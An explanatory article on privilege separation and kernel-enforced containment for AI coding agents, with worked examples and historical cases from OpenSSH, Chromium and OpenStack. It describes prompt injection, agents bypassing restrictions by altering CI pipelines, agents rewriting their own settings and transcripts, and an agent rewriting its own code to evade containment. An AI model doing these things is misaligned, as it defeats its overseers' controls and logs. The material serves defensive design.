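# Privilege separation between a host daemon and an AI agent

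## Processes, privileges and what an AI agent runs as

Privilege separation is a computer security technique that divides a system into separate programs and gives each one only the privileges its job requires. A privilege here is any right that the operating system or the hardware grants a program, such as writing to a certain file or changing the firewall. The technique predates AI agents by decades. An AI agent is a program through which a language model runs commands, edits files and uses the network on a computer. When privilege separation is applied to an agent, a supervisor with more rights than the agent enforces limits on it, and the agent lacks the rights to change them. The supervisor is often a host daemon, a program that runs in the background on the same machine.

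### What the operating system grants a program

A process is a running program. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls the hardware and shares it among processes. It gives each process an identifying number and its own region of memory. *Quine* (Ke, 2026) describes a system that runs AI agents as ordinary processes, so they get the same protections. The hardware prevents two agents from reading or writing each other's memory without an explicit arrangement.

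A process can do arithmetic in its own memory, but to open a file, send data over the network or start another process, it has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. This is also true of AI agents, so *ClawLess* (2026), a proposed security model for agents, enforces its rules at the system calls. This is awkward because Linux has accumulated system calls that do almost the same thing, including two for opening a file, and a rule against reading a file has to cover every call that could do it.

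The kernel identifies each user account by a number. Each file has a record of which accounts may read or change it, each process has the number of the account it runs under, and the kernel compares the two to decide whether the process may access the file. Root is the administrator's account, number 0 on Linux and other Unix systems. According to the Linux manual page *capabilities(7)*, processes running as root traditionally bypass all of the kernel's permission checks, while all other processes are subject to them in full.

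A daemon is a program that runs in the background without a user controlling it directly. The system usually starts it at boot. Examples include the scheduler that runs a nightly backup and the service that accepts remote logins. Many daemons run as root because their work needs rights that ordinary accounts lack.

A container is a group of processes that share the host's kernel, which confines them to their own view of the machine's files, network and other processes. A virtual machine is a whole computer simulated in software, with its own kernel. Anthropic rates a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation available for its coding agent, Claude Code.

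### From a line of text to a running command

Suppose a programmer opens a terminal in a project folder, starts a coding agent and types "fix this failing test". Two pieces of software handle the request. The language model, which usually runs in a data centre, takes in text and produces text. The agent program, which runs on the programmer's own machine, sends the model the request and a list of tools, which are operations the program can carry out for it. The program then acts on the model's reply.

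*From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026), a description of OpenAI's tooling, states that a model can only propose a tool call, which other software has to execute. The most powerful tool available to the model is normally the shell, the program that accepts typed commands. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) prints an example of a proposed shell call from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The proposal is a short, structured piece of text for the agent program to act on. It names the shell tool, gives the command and the folder to run it in, and carries an identifier that lets the program match the output to the request.

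Anthropic documents a complete run for a request of this kind. The model first proposes running the project's test command, `npm test`. The agent program executes it, three tests fail, and the program sends the output back to the model. The model then asks to read the faulty source file and its test file. Next it proposes editing the source file and rerunning the tests, and all three now pass. Finally, the model returns text with no tool call, which ends the loop. Larger jobs chain dozens of tool calls.

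When a model asks to run the tests, `npm test` executes whatever code the project's test files contain, which can include code the agent wrote a minute earlier. The test run may also start other programs that don't appear in the model's request. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that an agent program can inspect a command before it starts, but cannot see or control what the resulting subprocess does. The term "agent process" therefore has to cover the agent program and every command and subprocess it starts.

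### Whose rights the command has

On Linux, a child process inherits copies of its parent's user and group numbers, according to the manual page *credentials(7)*. In the failing-test job, the terminal runs under the programmer's account. It starts the agent program, which starts a shell, which starts the test runner, all under the same account. When a test tries to open a file, the kernel applies the programmer's permissions, whether the programmer typed the command that ran the test or a model proposed it.

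Vendors state this openly. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* (Wiesen) says that Codex, without further measures, can do everything the user can do. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) says the same of OpenClaw and Nanobot, general-purpose agents that people install on their own machines. It explains that a developer who builds on a software library decides what rights the finished program will have, whereas these agents arrive finished and take the full rights of whoever launches them.

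On a developer's machine, those rights give access to many files that an agent doesn't need when fixing a single test. NVIDIA mentions the folder of private keys that open other servers, tokens for online services stored in project settings, and start-up files that the shell runs automatically.

Commands inherit the agent's privileges by default, but several products now run them in a sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces. According to Wiesen, Codex by default can read files almost anywhere but can write only inside the project folder, and it has no internet access unless the user grants it. Cursor's code editor has a similar default, according to the company's *Terminal* documentation. Claude Code includes a sandbox for shell commands, but the user has to switch it on. Conductor, another product for running coding agents, runs them directly on the user's system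 without a sandbox.

According to the *Tool Permissions* page for Jan, an AI assistant, the desktop chat agent always runs its shell in a sandbox and has no shell if no sandbox is available. The command-line version runs unconfined by default, on the reasoning that a user starts it in their own project and trusts it as much as `make` or `git push`. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a build tool carries out instructions that somebody wrote beforehand. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) observes that an agent has no fixed program to examine in advance, because it composes its programs during the run from material that may come from strangers.

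Many agents have their own permission checks, but the privilege level at which those checks run is a problem. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent to an operating system: the model corresponds to an untrusted user, the tools to system calls, and the agent program to the kernel that arbitrates between them. The paper examines four agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) and finds that all four enforce file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text. The agent program therefore does the kernel's job without a kernel's higher privileges. Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about local agents, where every stage, including the permission check, runs with the same rights, so no internal barrier contains a fault in any of them.

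### Why an agent may act against its limits

Sometimes the cause is the model's own error, with no attacker involved. The model misjudges a command or names the wrong folder in a clean-up step, and the shell deletes a week's work. OpenAI warns that Codex in full access mode, which removes the sandbox, might take destructive actions unintentionally. A more capable model will make such mistakes less often.

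In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read, and the model follows them as though they came from its user. NVIDIA gives the examples of text planted in a code repository, a proposed change to the code, the project's history or an outside tool's reply. An agent fixing a test routinely reads a good deal of such material. Separating the harmful instructions from the rest is hard, partly because the model receives everything in one body of text. Pirch and colleagues found trusted and untrusted data mixed in this way in all four of the agents they examined. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a deeper difficulty, which is that agents are useful because they take direction from what they read. An agent learns to use a tool by letting the tool's documentation change its behaviour, so a filter that removed every outside instruction would remove that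 ability too.

An agent may also break a limit while pursuing the task its user set, even when it has understood the request and nobody has planted instructions for it. If a restriction keeps it from getting a test to pass, the model may propose a way around the restriction. Anthropic explains that when the agent program denies a tool call, the model receives the rejection as the result and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Most of these alternatives are what the user would want, but some do what the restriction was meant to prevent. For example, an agent that cannot repair a test might alter the pipeline, the automated system that builds and checks the code, so that the test no longer counts. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a paper on the security of AI coding agents, gives a closely related example in which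 permission to fix a failing test should not include permission to write to the pipeline.

Developers can address each of these causes in the model itself, which makes failures less likely but doesn't rule them out. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a model that correctly refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time still fails 1% of the time. An attacker can search for the inputs that cause those failures.

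### Limits that do not depend on intent

The kernel enforces containment when it handles a system call. If a process tries to write to a file, the kernel decides whether to allow it based on the account the process runs under, the restrictions that apply to it and the file it has named, regardless of the model's reasons. The kernel receives the same request whether the model deletes a file by mistake, at an attacker's request or as a shortcut, and the deletion fails in every case if the file is out of bounds. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* page presents these limits as a protection that remains after a prompt injection has succeeded, and notes that child processes inherit them. OpenAI's *Sandbox* page makes the same argument in terms of trust, saying that the user relies on enforced limits as well as on the agent's intentions.

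An early version of Codex for Windows used a network limit that depended on programs' cooperation. Wiesen and colleagues wanted a sandbox that could be installed without administrator rights, which ruled out the Windows firewall. They instead changed the settings that networked programs conventionally read, so that ordinary tools would try to connect and fail. This stopped much of the normal traffic, but programs that didn't read those settings kept their network access. Wiesen judged that a malicious agent could easily have got past the measure, and that plenty of well-meant software would have too, because it handled its own connections. The team dropped the original requirement and moved to firewall rules, which take administrator rights to set up.

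A sandbox permits any action within its limits, whatever the intent behind it. Anthropic cautions that a sandbox with any network access can still leak data the agent can read, and that an agent with write access to a project can still damage it. An injected instruction to ruin the programmer's source code would succeed in most of the sandboxes described above.

### The supervisor and the agent

The Windows case also shows why the enforcing component needs rights that the agent lacks. If the limits are in a file that the programmer can edit, an agent process running with the programmer's rights can edit it too. A supervisor with more privilege prevents this because it holds the rules and the means of enforcing them, and the agent process has no right to alter either. A host daemon suits this role well, since it can run under a different account, start before the agent, and restrict the agent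 at launch.

The more privileged process need not run as root. *Sandlock* (2026), a sandbox for agent code on Linux, works without administrator rights, and its supervisor is more privileged only because the confined commands have less privilege. Designers also disagree about whether to trust the agent program itself. *Sandlock* trusts it and confines the commands it starts. *Parallax* (2026), a proposed architecture for agents, treats the whole agent process as untrusted, including the part that runs the model's reasoning. That process can only propose actions, which a separate process checks and carries out. The choice affects which of the agent's tools are confined. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox confines shell commands but not the program's own file-editing tools, which run directly on the host. Running the entire program in a container or a virtual machine confines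 those tools too.

The privileges left on the agent's side should follow least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the rights its current task requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends this rule for AI agents, with rights that change as the task does. For the failing test, the agent would have access to the project's source files and permission to run the tests, but no access to the private keys or the pipeline.

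## What the separation guarantees, and why

Giving a supervisor more rights than the agent has is useful only if the agent cannot change its own limits in some other way. Stating the guarantee exactly requires two sets: everything that keeps the limits in force, and everything the agent can change.

### The containment property

The control set (C) is everything that keeps the limits in force. It contains the policy, meaning the rules about which files, network destinations and operations the agent may use, and the program that enforces those rules. C also includes the settings that start this program, because anyone who edits them can make the program load other rules after the next reboot, or not start at all. The logs belong to C because the machine's owner relies on them to notice a failure. C also contains every credential, such as a password or an access token, that lets someone change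 any of these things.

The agent's reach (R) is everything the agent process can change, directly or through another program. Working it out takes several rounds:

1. Begin with R₀, everything the agent process can write with its own rights.
2. Examine each program outside the agent process. If it runs, obeys or interprets something in R₀, add whatever it will change as a result. The enlarged set is R₁.
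3. Do the same with R₁, because one program may change a file that another program obeys. Stop when a round adds nothing new.

For a fixed list of files and programs, the rounds must end, and the final set is R. The containment property holds when R and C have no members in common (R ∩ C = ∅).

By construction, R contains every change the agent can bring about. If R and C do not overlap, no series of actions by the agent can alter C, so the agent finishes under the same limits it started with. The kernel enforces these limits, so they hold whether or not the model tries to get around them. The argument assumes that the kernel and the hardware work correctly and that R is complete, which may stop being true when someone installs a new program that extends R.

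How much an outside program adds to R depends on how much the agent's text can control in it. A program that executes an agent-written script adds everything the program itself can write. One that reads a single number from the file and rejects anything else adds only what the number controls. Credentials can extend R even if the agent can only read them. If the agent reads an administrator's token and sends it with a request to a service that accepts it, R includes whatever the service changes in response.

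Logs need a slightly more precise definition, because the agent causes a new entry whenever it does something. A true entry about the agent's own action doesn't count as a change to C, because recording those actions is the log's purpose, but altering, deleting or suppressing entries does.

### A worked example

Suppose a coding agent works in a project folder and may use the network only to download software packages. A policy file lists the permitted sites. A network proxy, a program that relays connections, refuses any site not on the list, and a log records each connection. C consists of the policy file, the proxy (its program file, settings and running process) and the log.

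If everything runs under the programmer's account, R₀ already contains all of C. The agent could add a site to the policy or erase the log. It could also replace the proxy, because the kernel normally lets a process stop others that run under the same account.

If a privileged supervisor owns the policy file, the proxy and the log, and the agent process has only the rights of its own ordinary account, R₀ shrinks to the project files. The proxy does interpret the agent's connection requests, but it responds only by relaying or refusing each connection and logging what it did. R therefore contains nothing from C.

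Finally, suppose there is also a nightly backup task that runs with the supervisor's rights and takes its instructions from a file in the project folder, perhaps so that programmers can choose what to back up. If those instructions can include commands, R₁ contains everything the supervisor can write.

| Item | In C? | In R: one account for everything | In R: separate supervisor | In R: separate supervisor and backup task |
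|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project files | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Policy file | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Network proxy | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Log | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **R ∩ C** | | Policy, proxy, log | Empty | Policy, proxy, log |

Adding the backup task does not change the policy file's owner or permissions, so an administrator who checked only those would find nothing wrong. The fault is in the backup task, which has become a confused deputy, a privileged program that uses its own rights on behalf of a less privileged one. The administrator can fix this by running the backup under an account that cannot write to C, or by moving the task's instructions to a file that the agent cannot change.

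### Anderson's requirements

The idea is older than AI agents, and programs such as OpenSSH, which handles remote logins, already rely on it. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Its main worry was a malicious user who had legitimate access and could write and run programs on the machine, as an AI agent can. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended controlling such a user with a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be an access matrix, a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and the permitted operations in the cells.

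Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that its subject can alter is worthless.
- It must always run. If some programs are exempt from it, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same requirements.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

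GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell mainframe, was Anderson's example of failure. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read from or write to a device, the program called the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended, so the check did not always run. Even if the operating system itself counted as the checking mechanism, it was too large to analyse completely, at between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions including its supporting software. Test teams had also broken into it several times.

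Privilege separation prevents the agent from tampering with the supervisor, a property expressed as R ∩ C = ∅. It doesn't make the checks complete or correct.

In the worked example, the checks are incomplete if the agent can open a network connection without going through the proxy. The containment property still holds, because the agent hasn't touched the policy, the proxy or the log, but the policy restricts nothing. The supervisor must also block direct connections, for instance with a firewall rule that lets only the proxy's account use the network. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form of this condition for its proposed supervisor, which controls an agent's access to models, tools and storage. The agent must have no other way to reach any of them, such as a leftover credential or a direct path to a database. The paper says that whoever deploys the system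 is responsible for ensuring this, and acknowledges that its entire security argument depends on it.

Separation does not ensure correctness either. If a typo in the policy permits far too many sites, the supervisor will protect the typo along with the rest of the file. The supervisor and the kernel may also have bugs, and both belong to the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the limits to hold. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which analyses coding agents as if they were operating systems, cites seL4 as evidence that a real kernel can meet Anderson's standard of verification. seL4 is a small kernel whose developers proved mathematically that its code matches its specification. Coding agents mostly run on Linux, Windows and macOS, which are far larger than GCOS III was and have no such proof.

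### The safety question

R was easy to work out in the example because it had only a few items and one troublesome program. On a real machine, programs constantly create files, start other programs and grant rights, and each of these actions changes the access matrix. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) examines how much anyone can know in advance about such a system.

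Their model consists of an access matrix and a fixed list of commands that change it. Each command first tests whether certain rights are present in certain cells. If they are, it performs a sequence of basic operations, each of which adds or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a row or column. In one example, a process that creates a file becomes its owner, and the owner may let any other process read, write or execute the file. The safety question is whether, from a given starting matrix, some sequence of commands could put a particular right into a cell that did not already have it.

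In these terms, the containment property requires that no sequence of commands ever lets the agent write to anything in C. The outside program that obeys an agent-written file becomes one more command, which gives the agent the use of the program's rights if the agent can write to the file. Harrison and colleagues include a similar command that lets one process read a file through another. The command adds the right to read and immediately deletes it, so the matrix is the same before and after, but the access still counts. For the same reason, comparing permissions before and after an agent's run could miss a change to the policy.

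Harrison and colleagues proved that the safety question is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system. Their proof uses the access matrix to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Rights in the cells represent the symbols on the machine's tape, commands carry out its steps, and a chosen right leaks exactly when the machine reaches a chosen final state. No algorithm can predict for every Turing machine whether it will reach such a state, so the safety question is undecidable too. The proof requires an unlimited supply of new rows and columns, so it doesn't apply to a fixed list of files and programs.

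In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li corrected two errors in the 1976 paper, neither of which affected the main result. They also distinguished several versions of the question. The version that suits an agent is whether a given program can ever gain a given right to a given object, if it lacked that right at the start. They proved that this is undecidable too.

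One of their examples shows that safety depends on which right is in question. At the start, Alice owns a single file and nobody has the right to read it. Any user can create a file and become its owner, so the right to own spreads all the time, which is usually harmless. The right to read cannot spread, because the only command that grants it requires an owner who already has it. This proves safety for one right in one system. The undecidability theorem allows such proofs, as Harrison and colleagues explained. It rules out only a method that would work for every system.

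Restricting what the commands can do makes the question easier. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for systems in which each command performs one basic operation, though they conceded that these systems are not very realistic. Creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations, so even their example of simple file sharing falls outside the restriction. Tripunitara and Li confirmed that the problem is NP-complete for these systems, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

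A more useful restriction is the Take-Grant model, which represents a system as a graph where points stand for programs and files, and arrows stand for rights. One special right lets its holder take another's rights, and a second lets the holder grant its own. *Analysis of access in the Take-Grant model* (2012) explains that access can spread between two points if a path of arrows carrying these rights connects them. R grows similarly, from one program to the next. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of Bishop's textbook on computer security, credits Jones, Lipton and Snyder with a system, also from 1976, in which an algorithm can settle the question in time proportional to the system's size. Researchers are still working out which cases are easy and which are impossible, most recently in *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (2025).

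Automated searches can find leaks in systems that fit no convenient model, but they can't always show that a system has none. *Towards a Uniform Framework for Dynamic Analysis of Access Control Models* (2017) describes the safety question as semi-decidable. A program that systematically tries every sequence of commands will eventually find a leak if one exists, but may run forever if none does. Anderson had noticed a similar limit with the teams that the Air Force used to test its computers. They could reveal flaws, but if a team found none, the system's security remained unknown.

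Anyone who wants to be sure of R therefore has to design the system so that the proof is easy. If the supervisor fixes the agent's rights at launch and no command can add to them, R₀ cannot grow. The developer must then list the outside programs that use agent-written files and examine each one, because the proof covers only the programs on that list. Making a complete list is probably a bigger practical obstacle than undecidability, since a developer's machine may have an editor, a version-control tool and various background services that all read the project folder.

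### Rules inside the agent program and outside it

A developer can write a rule into the model's input, build a check into the agent program, or have a separate supervisor enforce the restriction. Li and colleagues applied Anderson's requirements to eleven kinds of defence. Four work through the model's input, including rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model. None of these is tamper-proof, because injected text can override the rule, or verifiable, because its effect depends on a neural network's behaviour. All seven defences outside the model met the requirements to resist tampering and always run, but only three fully met the requirement to be verifiable.

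A check can run outside the model but still inside the agent process. One of the seven defences is the hook, a check that the agent program runs before a tool call. Li and colleagues rate hooks as tamper-proof, which is reasonable if the only threat is text in the model's input. But if the agent process can edit a hook, or the settings that switch it on, the hook is in R and the containment property fails.

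Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest this is a realistic concern. They ran Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI in containers, and with approval prompts switched off, each agent could write to its own settings file in all five runs. The study did not test whether the programs then adopted the changes. The agent programs also keep their own transcripts, and two of the three agents could rewrite theirs, which puts the log in R too. File checks applied only to individual tools, so an agent could use one tool to make a write that another had blocked. They conclude that a check outside the model is necessary but not sufficient.

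Separate policy products can have the same weakness. Zou and colleagues cite Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, whose policy engine shares a process with the agents it governs. Microsoft itself makes clear that the toolkit does not offer kernel-level isolation.

Checks inside the agent program do have the advantage of more information. The program records the task the user set and where each piece of text came from, while the kernel receives only system calls. *AgentKernel* would therefore combine both levels. A check on the purpose of a tool call would produce a list of permitted system calls, and the kernel would enforce that list on the tool and every process the tool starts. The same division makes sense for simpler systems, because checks inside the program can catch many bad actions early, but any limit that must hold needs enforcement from outside.

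### Enforcement in a higher privilege domain

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) contains the strictest recent statement of this principle. The researchers had to contain an agent that had administrator rights inside its virtual machines, so R₀ included everything in those machines. The agent could disable any protection installed there, such as a firewall, a monitoring daemon or an off switch, and the researchers had several times observed it rewriting its own code. They adopted a single rule for their design, which they recommend for all future experiments with agents that can modify themselves or gain privileges: "all containment enforcement resides in a higher privilege domain than the agent."

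In the design by Guan and colleagues, the higher domain is the host operating system, which runs the virtual machines. The host has a firewall that blocks traffic by default, a proxy that intercepts web requests, and a service that must issue a permit before an agent starts. Two of the permit checks run in the agent's own code, and Guan and colleagues state that editing the code is enough to bypass them. Another runs on the host, where the permit service checks the network address that the host's kernel reports for the request. Because somebody could remove the whole permit procedure from the agent's code, the researchers treat it only as a guard against accidental launches on the wrong machine. For containment, they rely on the virtual machines and the host's network controls.

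Even with the controls on the host, the researchers found a slightly loose firewall rule in a review after the experiments. The gap was low-severity, and a stricter rule closes it. Containment also depends on the software that runs the virtual machines, the hardware that restricts the graphics cards' access to memory, and the network for managing the machines.

A higher privilege domain doesn't guarantee the containment property on its own either. In the worked example, the policy, the proxy and the log all belonged to the privileged supervisor, but the agent could still change them through the backup task.

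### What the property does not promise

The containment property protects only the limits themselves, so the agent can still damage the project or leak data through a permitted site while staying within them. Least privilege reduces this danger, particularly if the agent needs explicit authorisation for any right beyond its current task. Whatever grants that authorisation then belongs in C, because an agent that could approve its own requests would have no real limits.

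The property doesn't keep anything secret, since R is a set of things the agent can change. For example, the agent may be able to read the policy file and learn which sites it is allowed to reach. Even if the supervisor blocks every forbidden read and connection, information may pass through a side channel, which is a by-product of computation such as timing. Two programs that share a processor affect each other's speed, and each can measure the effect.

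Anderson noted that a reference monitor also depends on reliable identification of users, physical protection of the machine and its communication lines, and working hardware.

The property also does not keep the supervisor running. A supervisor may crash because of a bug, run out of memory or fill its disk with log entries, and an agent might cause such a failure just by making many permitted requests. A system that fails closed stops the agent when enforcement is missing or broken, which preserves the limits but halts the work. If the system instead lets the agent continue, the limits no longer apply, even though nobody changed a rule. Li and colleagues tested this for the monitors in Claude Code and Codex that use a model to approve or block actions. They simulated five kinds of failure, including an empty reply and a dropped connection, and both monitors blocked the action every time,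 after one to three minutes of retries.

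## How earlier software was split by privilege

Long before AI agents existed, login servers, web browsers and cloud software processed untrusted input while holding privileges that its senders should not have. Some of their developers split these programs in two and published how much overhead the split added and which flaws it would confine. Agent supervisors borrow much from those designs, but agents differ from the older programs in ways that weaken the comparison.

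### Four principles from 1975

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out design principles for secure systems. They drew these principles from experience because nobody had a method for building a large system without security flaws. Four of the principles apply directly to splitting a program.

Least privilege limits the damage from a mistake. It also shortens an investigation, because only the programs that held a right could have misused it. Economy of mechanism, which means keeping the protection mechanism small and simple, was also one of Anderson's requirements. Flaws that open an unwanted path rarely show up in normal use because users don't try that path. Somebody has to find them by reading the code line by line, which is easier when the code is small and simple.

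Complete mediation is Anderson's requirement that the check always run, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Under fail-safe defaults, a program has only the access that a rule permits. If a needed rule is missing, legitimate work fails and somebody complains, whereas a missing entry in a list of forbidden things leaves a gap that may go unnoticed.

Saltzer and Schroeder also described separation of privilege, the principle that an action should need two keys, as a bank's safe-deposit box does. This is different from privilege separation. In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) judged that least privilege had become a staple of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive".

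### OpenSSH

OpenSSH's daemon, which handles remote logins, used to start a process for each connection and run it as root for the whole session. The process needed root to sign messages with the server's private key, create terminals and start programs under the user's account. A bug almost anywhere in its code could therefore give a stranger on the internet control of the machine.

Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, explain why an external sandbox would not have solved this. A sandbox cannot tell whether a user has logged in successfully, so it has to permit everything that any logged-in user might do. They split the program itself, and a connection now goes through these steps:

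1. The daemon accepts the connection and starts a privileged process, the monitor. The monitor starts an unprivileged child.
2. The child confines itself to an empty directory where it cannot create files, and switches to an otherwise unused account. Only then does it start reading data from the network.
3. When the child needs a privileged operation, it sends the monitor a request over a private connection. The monitor has a fixed table of request types, and the stage of the login determines which of them it accepts. At first it accepts only two, both for setting up encryption. Next it accepts only a user name to validate, and after that the login methods, such as a password.
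4. The monitor checks the request, carries it out and returns the result. If the child sends a request that the current stage does not allow, the monitor terminates.
5. Once the monitor has confirmed the login, the child hands over the state of the session, including its encryption keys, and exits. The monitor starts a new child, which switches to the user's account and picks up the session.
6. The new child has the user's rights and no others. It still needs the monitor for a few things, mainly creating a terminal and renewing the encryption keys.

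Replacing the child process in step 5 is awkward but necessary, because Unix systems generally let only root change the account a process runs under.

The child's requests return results but not the secrets used to produce them. For example, to prove the server's identity, the child sends the monitor a digest of the values exchanged so far, and the monitor returns a signature made with a private key that never leaves it. When the child needs a terminal, the monitor opens the device and gives the child access to that one open file.

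After the developers split OpenSSH by privilege, 32.3% of the code still ran with privilege, counting the encryption and compression libraries, and about 25% of OpenSSH's own code did. They changed about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000. An uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds, up from 0.767, and sending a 10-megabyte file took 1.994 seconds, up from 1.989. Both differences are smaller than the measurement error.

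Provos and colleagues estimate from the line counts that two thirds of newly found bugs would no longer give an attacker extra privilege. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure because it assumes that bugs are spread evenly through the code.

Past flaws are better evidence, and the paper describes five that the split would have contained. Three could have given root access to someone who had not logged in: an integer overflow in code that processed network packets, a bug in the compression library zlib, and a bug in one of the login methods. With the split, that person would have controlled only a process in an empty directory. The other two could have given root access to a logged-in user, who with the split would have gained no extra privileges. No audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found the zlib bug. Some of the five flaws were unknown when the developers wrote the split, so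 the developers could not have designed it around them. However, five cases are too few to give a success rate.

Provos announced the project in *Separating OpenSSH's Privileges For Safety*, hoping that privilege escalation would become impossible. The paper makes a weaker claim. It assumes that the kernel's system calls are secure, though a footnote cites an exception, a bug in the OpenBSD operating system that let an attacker run code in the kernel. The child could also open local network connections, which is dangerous if another service trusts requests based on their source address. A malformed request might exploit a bug in the monitor, so the developers allowed only a short list of requests and checked them strictly. OpenSSH has since made the split mandatory.

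### Chromium

A browser is harder to secure than a login server because it runs code from every website the user visits. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis) describes how Chromium, the open-source basis of Google Chrome, divides work between a renderer and a browser process. The renderer interprets web pages, including their images and scripts, inside a sandbox. The browser process runs with the user's rights and handles files, saved passwords and the network.

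The division extends even to small tasks. The browser process downloads a website's icon but sends it to the renderer for decoding, because image decoders have a history of security flaws. The renderer returns a plain grid of pixels. To upload a file, the user picks it in a window that the browser process displays, and that choice authorises the renderer to upload only that file.

To evaluate the design, Barth and colleagues took 129 flaws patched in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari in the year to July 2008 and worked out where each would have occurred in Chromium.

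| Type of flaw | Renderer | Browser process | Unclassified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 87 | 33 | 9 | 129 |
| Flaws that let an attacker run any code | 38 | 11 | 5 | 54 |

The sandbox would have mitigated the 38 code-execution flaws in the renderer, 70% of the 54 counted. Eight of the 11 flaws in the browser process came from poorly checked input to system calls. More sandboxing would probably not have helped with those eight, since the browser has to make the calls somewhere. The counts are rough, partly because a single Firefox entry could cover 20 or 30 separate bugs.

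Chromium had to make exceptions to its sandbox so that existing websites would work. Plug-ins such as Flash ran outside the sandbox with the user's full rights by default, because they were written to use the microphone and write files. The renderer could request any web address, since pages routinely include images from other sites. Before the first release, the team found a flaw in a library for reading XML, a document format, that let a malicious page request material it should not have been able to read. The browser process refused the page's requests for files on the user's disk but carried out its requests to other websites.

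The design also fell short on economy of mechanism, since the browser process had about 700,000 lines of code, compared with a million in the renderer. *Chrome Security / Site Isolation & Spectre* (Reis, 2019) describes the same basic split in a browser that had grown to more than 5 million lines of C++.

### OpenStack

OpenStack is open-source software for running cloud data centres. Its services need root for some jobs, and for years they got it through a tool called rootwrap, which ran command lines as root if they matched an approved list. OpenStack's *Privilege Separation Daemon*, a design document usually shortened to privsep, explains why the list failed. The compute service needed to take ownership of files that its virtual machines had produced. The list could not be limited to those files, so it permitted the command for changing a file's owner with any arguments, which amounted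 to full root access. Privsep replaced command lines with functions that describe a task, such as "take ownership of VM output file", so that the privileged side has enough context to decide whether to allow it.

The privileged process in this design is "written to assume it is possibly under attack by the unprivileged process". Several other choices follow from that rule:

- The two sides exchange only simple data, such as numbers, text and lists. Richer formats can cause the receiving program to run code while it unpacks a message.
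- If the privileged process stops unexpectedly, nothing restarts it automatically. The cause is a bug and perhaps an attack, and a restart would give the attacker another attempt.
- In the strictest set-up, neither side can write to the configuration files or to the folders from which the program loads its code.
- The privileged process can hold a few capabilities, which are separate portions of root's power, instead of all of it. As a service grows, its capabilities pile up until the process is nearly root again, so a service with varied needs can run several privileged processes with different sets.

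The design works only if developers keep each function narrow. OpenStack's user guide contrasts a function that overwrites one particular file, the login greeting, with one that overwrites any file, which would defeat the purpose of the split. In practice, developers often wrote broad functions. A migration plan discussed on OpenStack's mailing list had them first convert the old commands into generic functions and narrow these later. They expected to postpone the narrowing for existing code in the compute service. In 2021 an OpenStack developer complained that collecting the privileged functions in shared modules had encouraged overly broad ones with far too much privilege. Ubuntu's *CVE-2022-38065* (2022) records a flaw in which overly permissive functions could lead to increased privileges.

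### How far the comparison with agents holds

*Parallax* applies OpenSSH's principle by separating an agent's reasoning from the execution of its actions. *Twin Agent* (2026) uses the term "privilege separation" in a different sense, for dividing an agent into two models. One can take high-impact actions but never sees untrusted text, and the other reads that text but cannot take those actions.

Much of the older engineering would work unchanged in an agent's supervisor. The supervisor could handle access tokens the way OpenSSH handles message signing, adding the token to an approved request itself so that the agent can use a service without ever reading the token. OpenStack's experience with command lists is a warning to anyone who plans to let an agent run selected commands as root.

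The figures for contained flaws do not carry over to agents. An attacker needed one bug to control OpenSSH's unprivileged child and another in the monitor to gain root. An agent process runs arbitrary commands as part of its normal work, so an attacker who misleads the model can control the process without the first bug. The two-thirds estimate for OpenSSH and the 70% for Chromium are the shares of bugs on the unprivileged side, where an agent's attacker doesn't need one. The remaining flaws, in the privileged side and the kernel, matter more for agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) accordingly treats the model as a potential attacker of the trusted computing base. Every interface the model can reach has to withstand hostile use, just as a kernel has to handle any system call from a hostile process.

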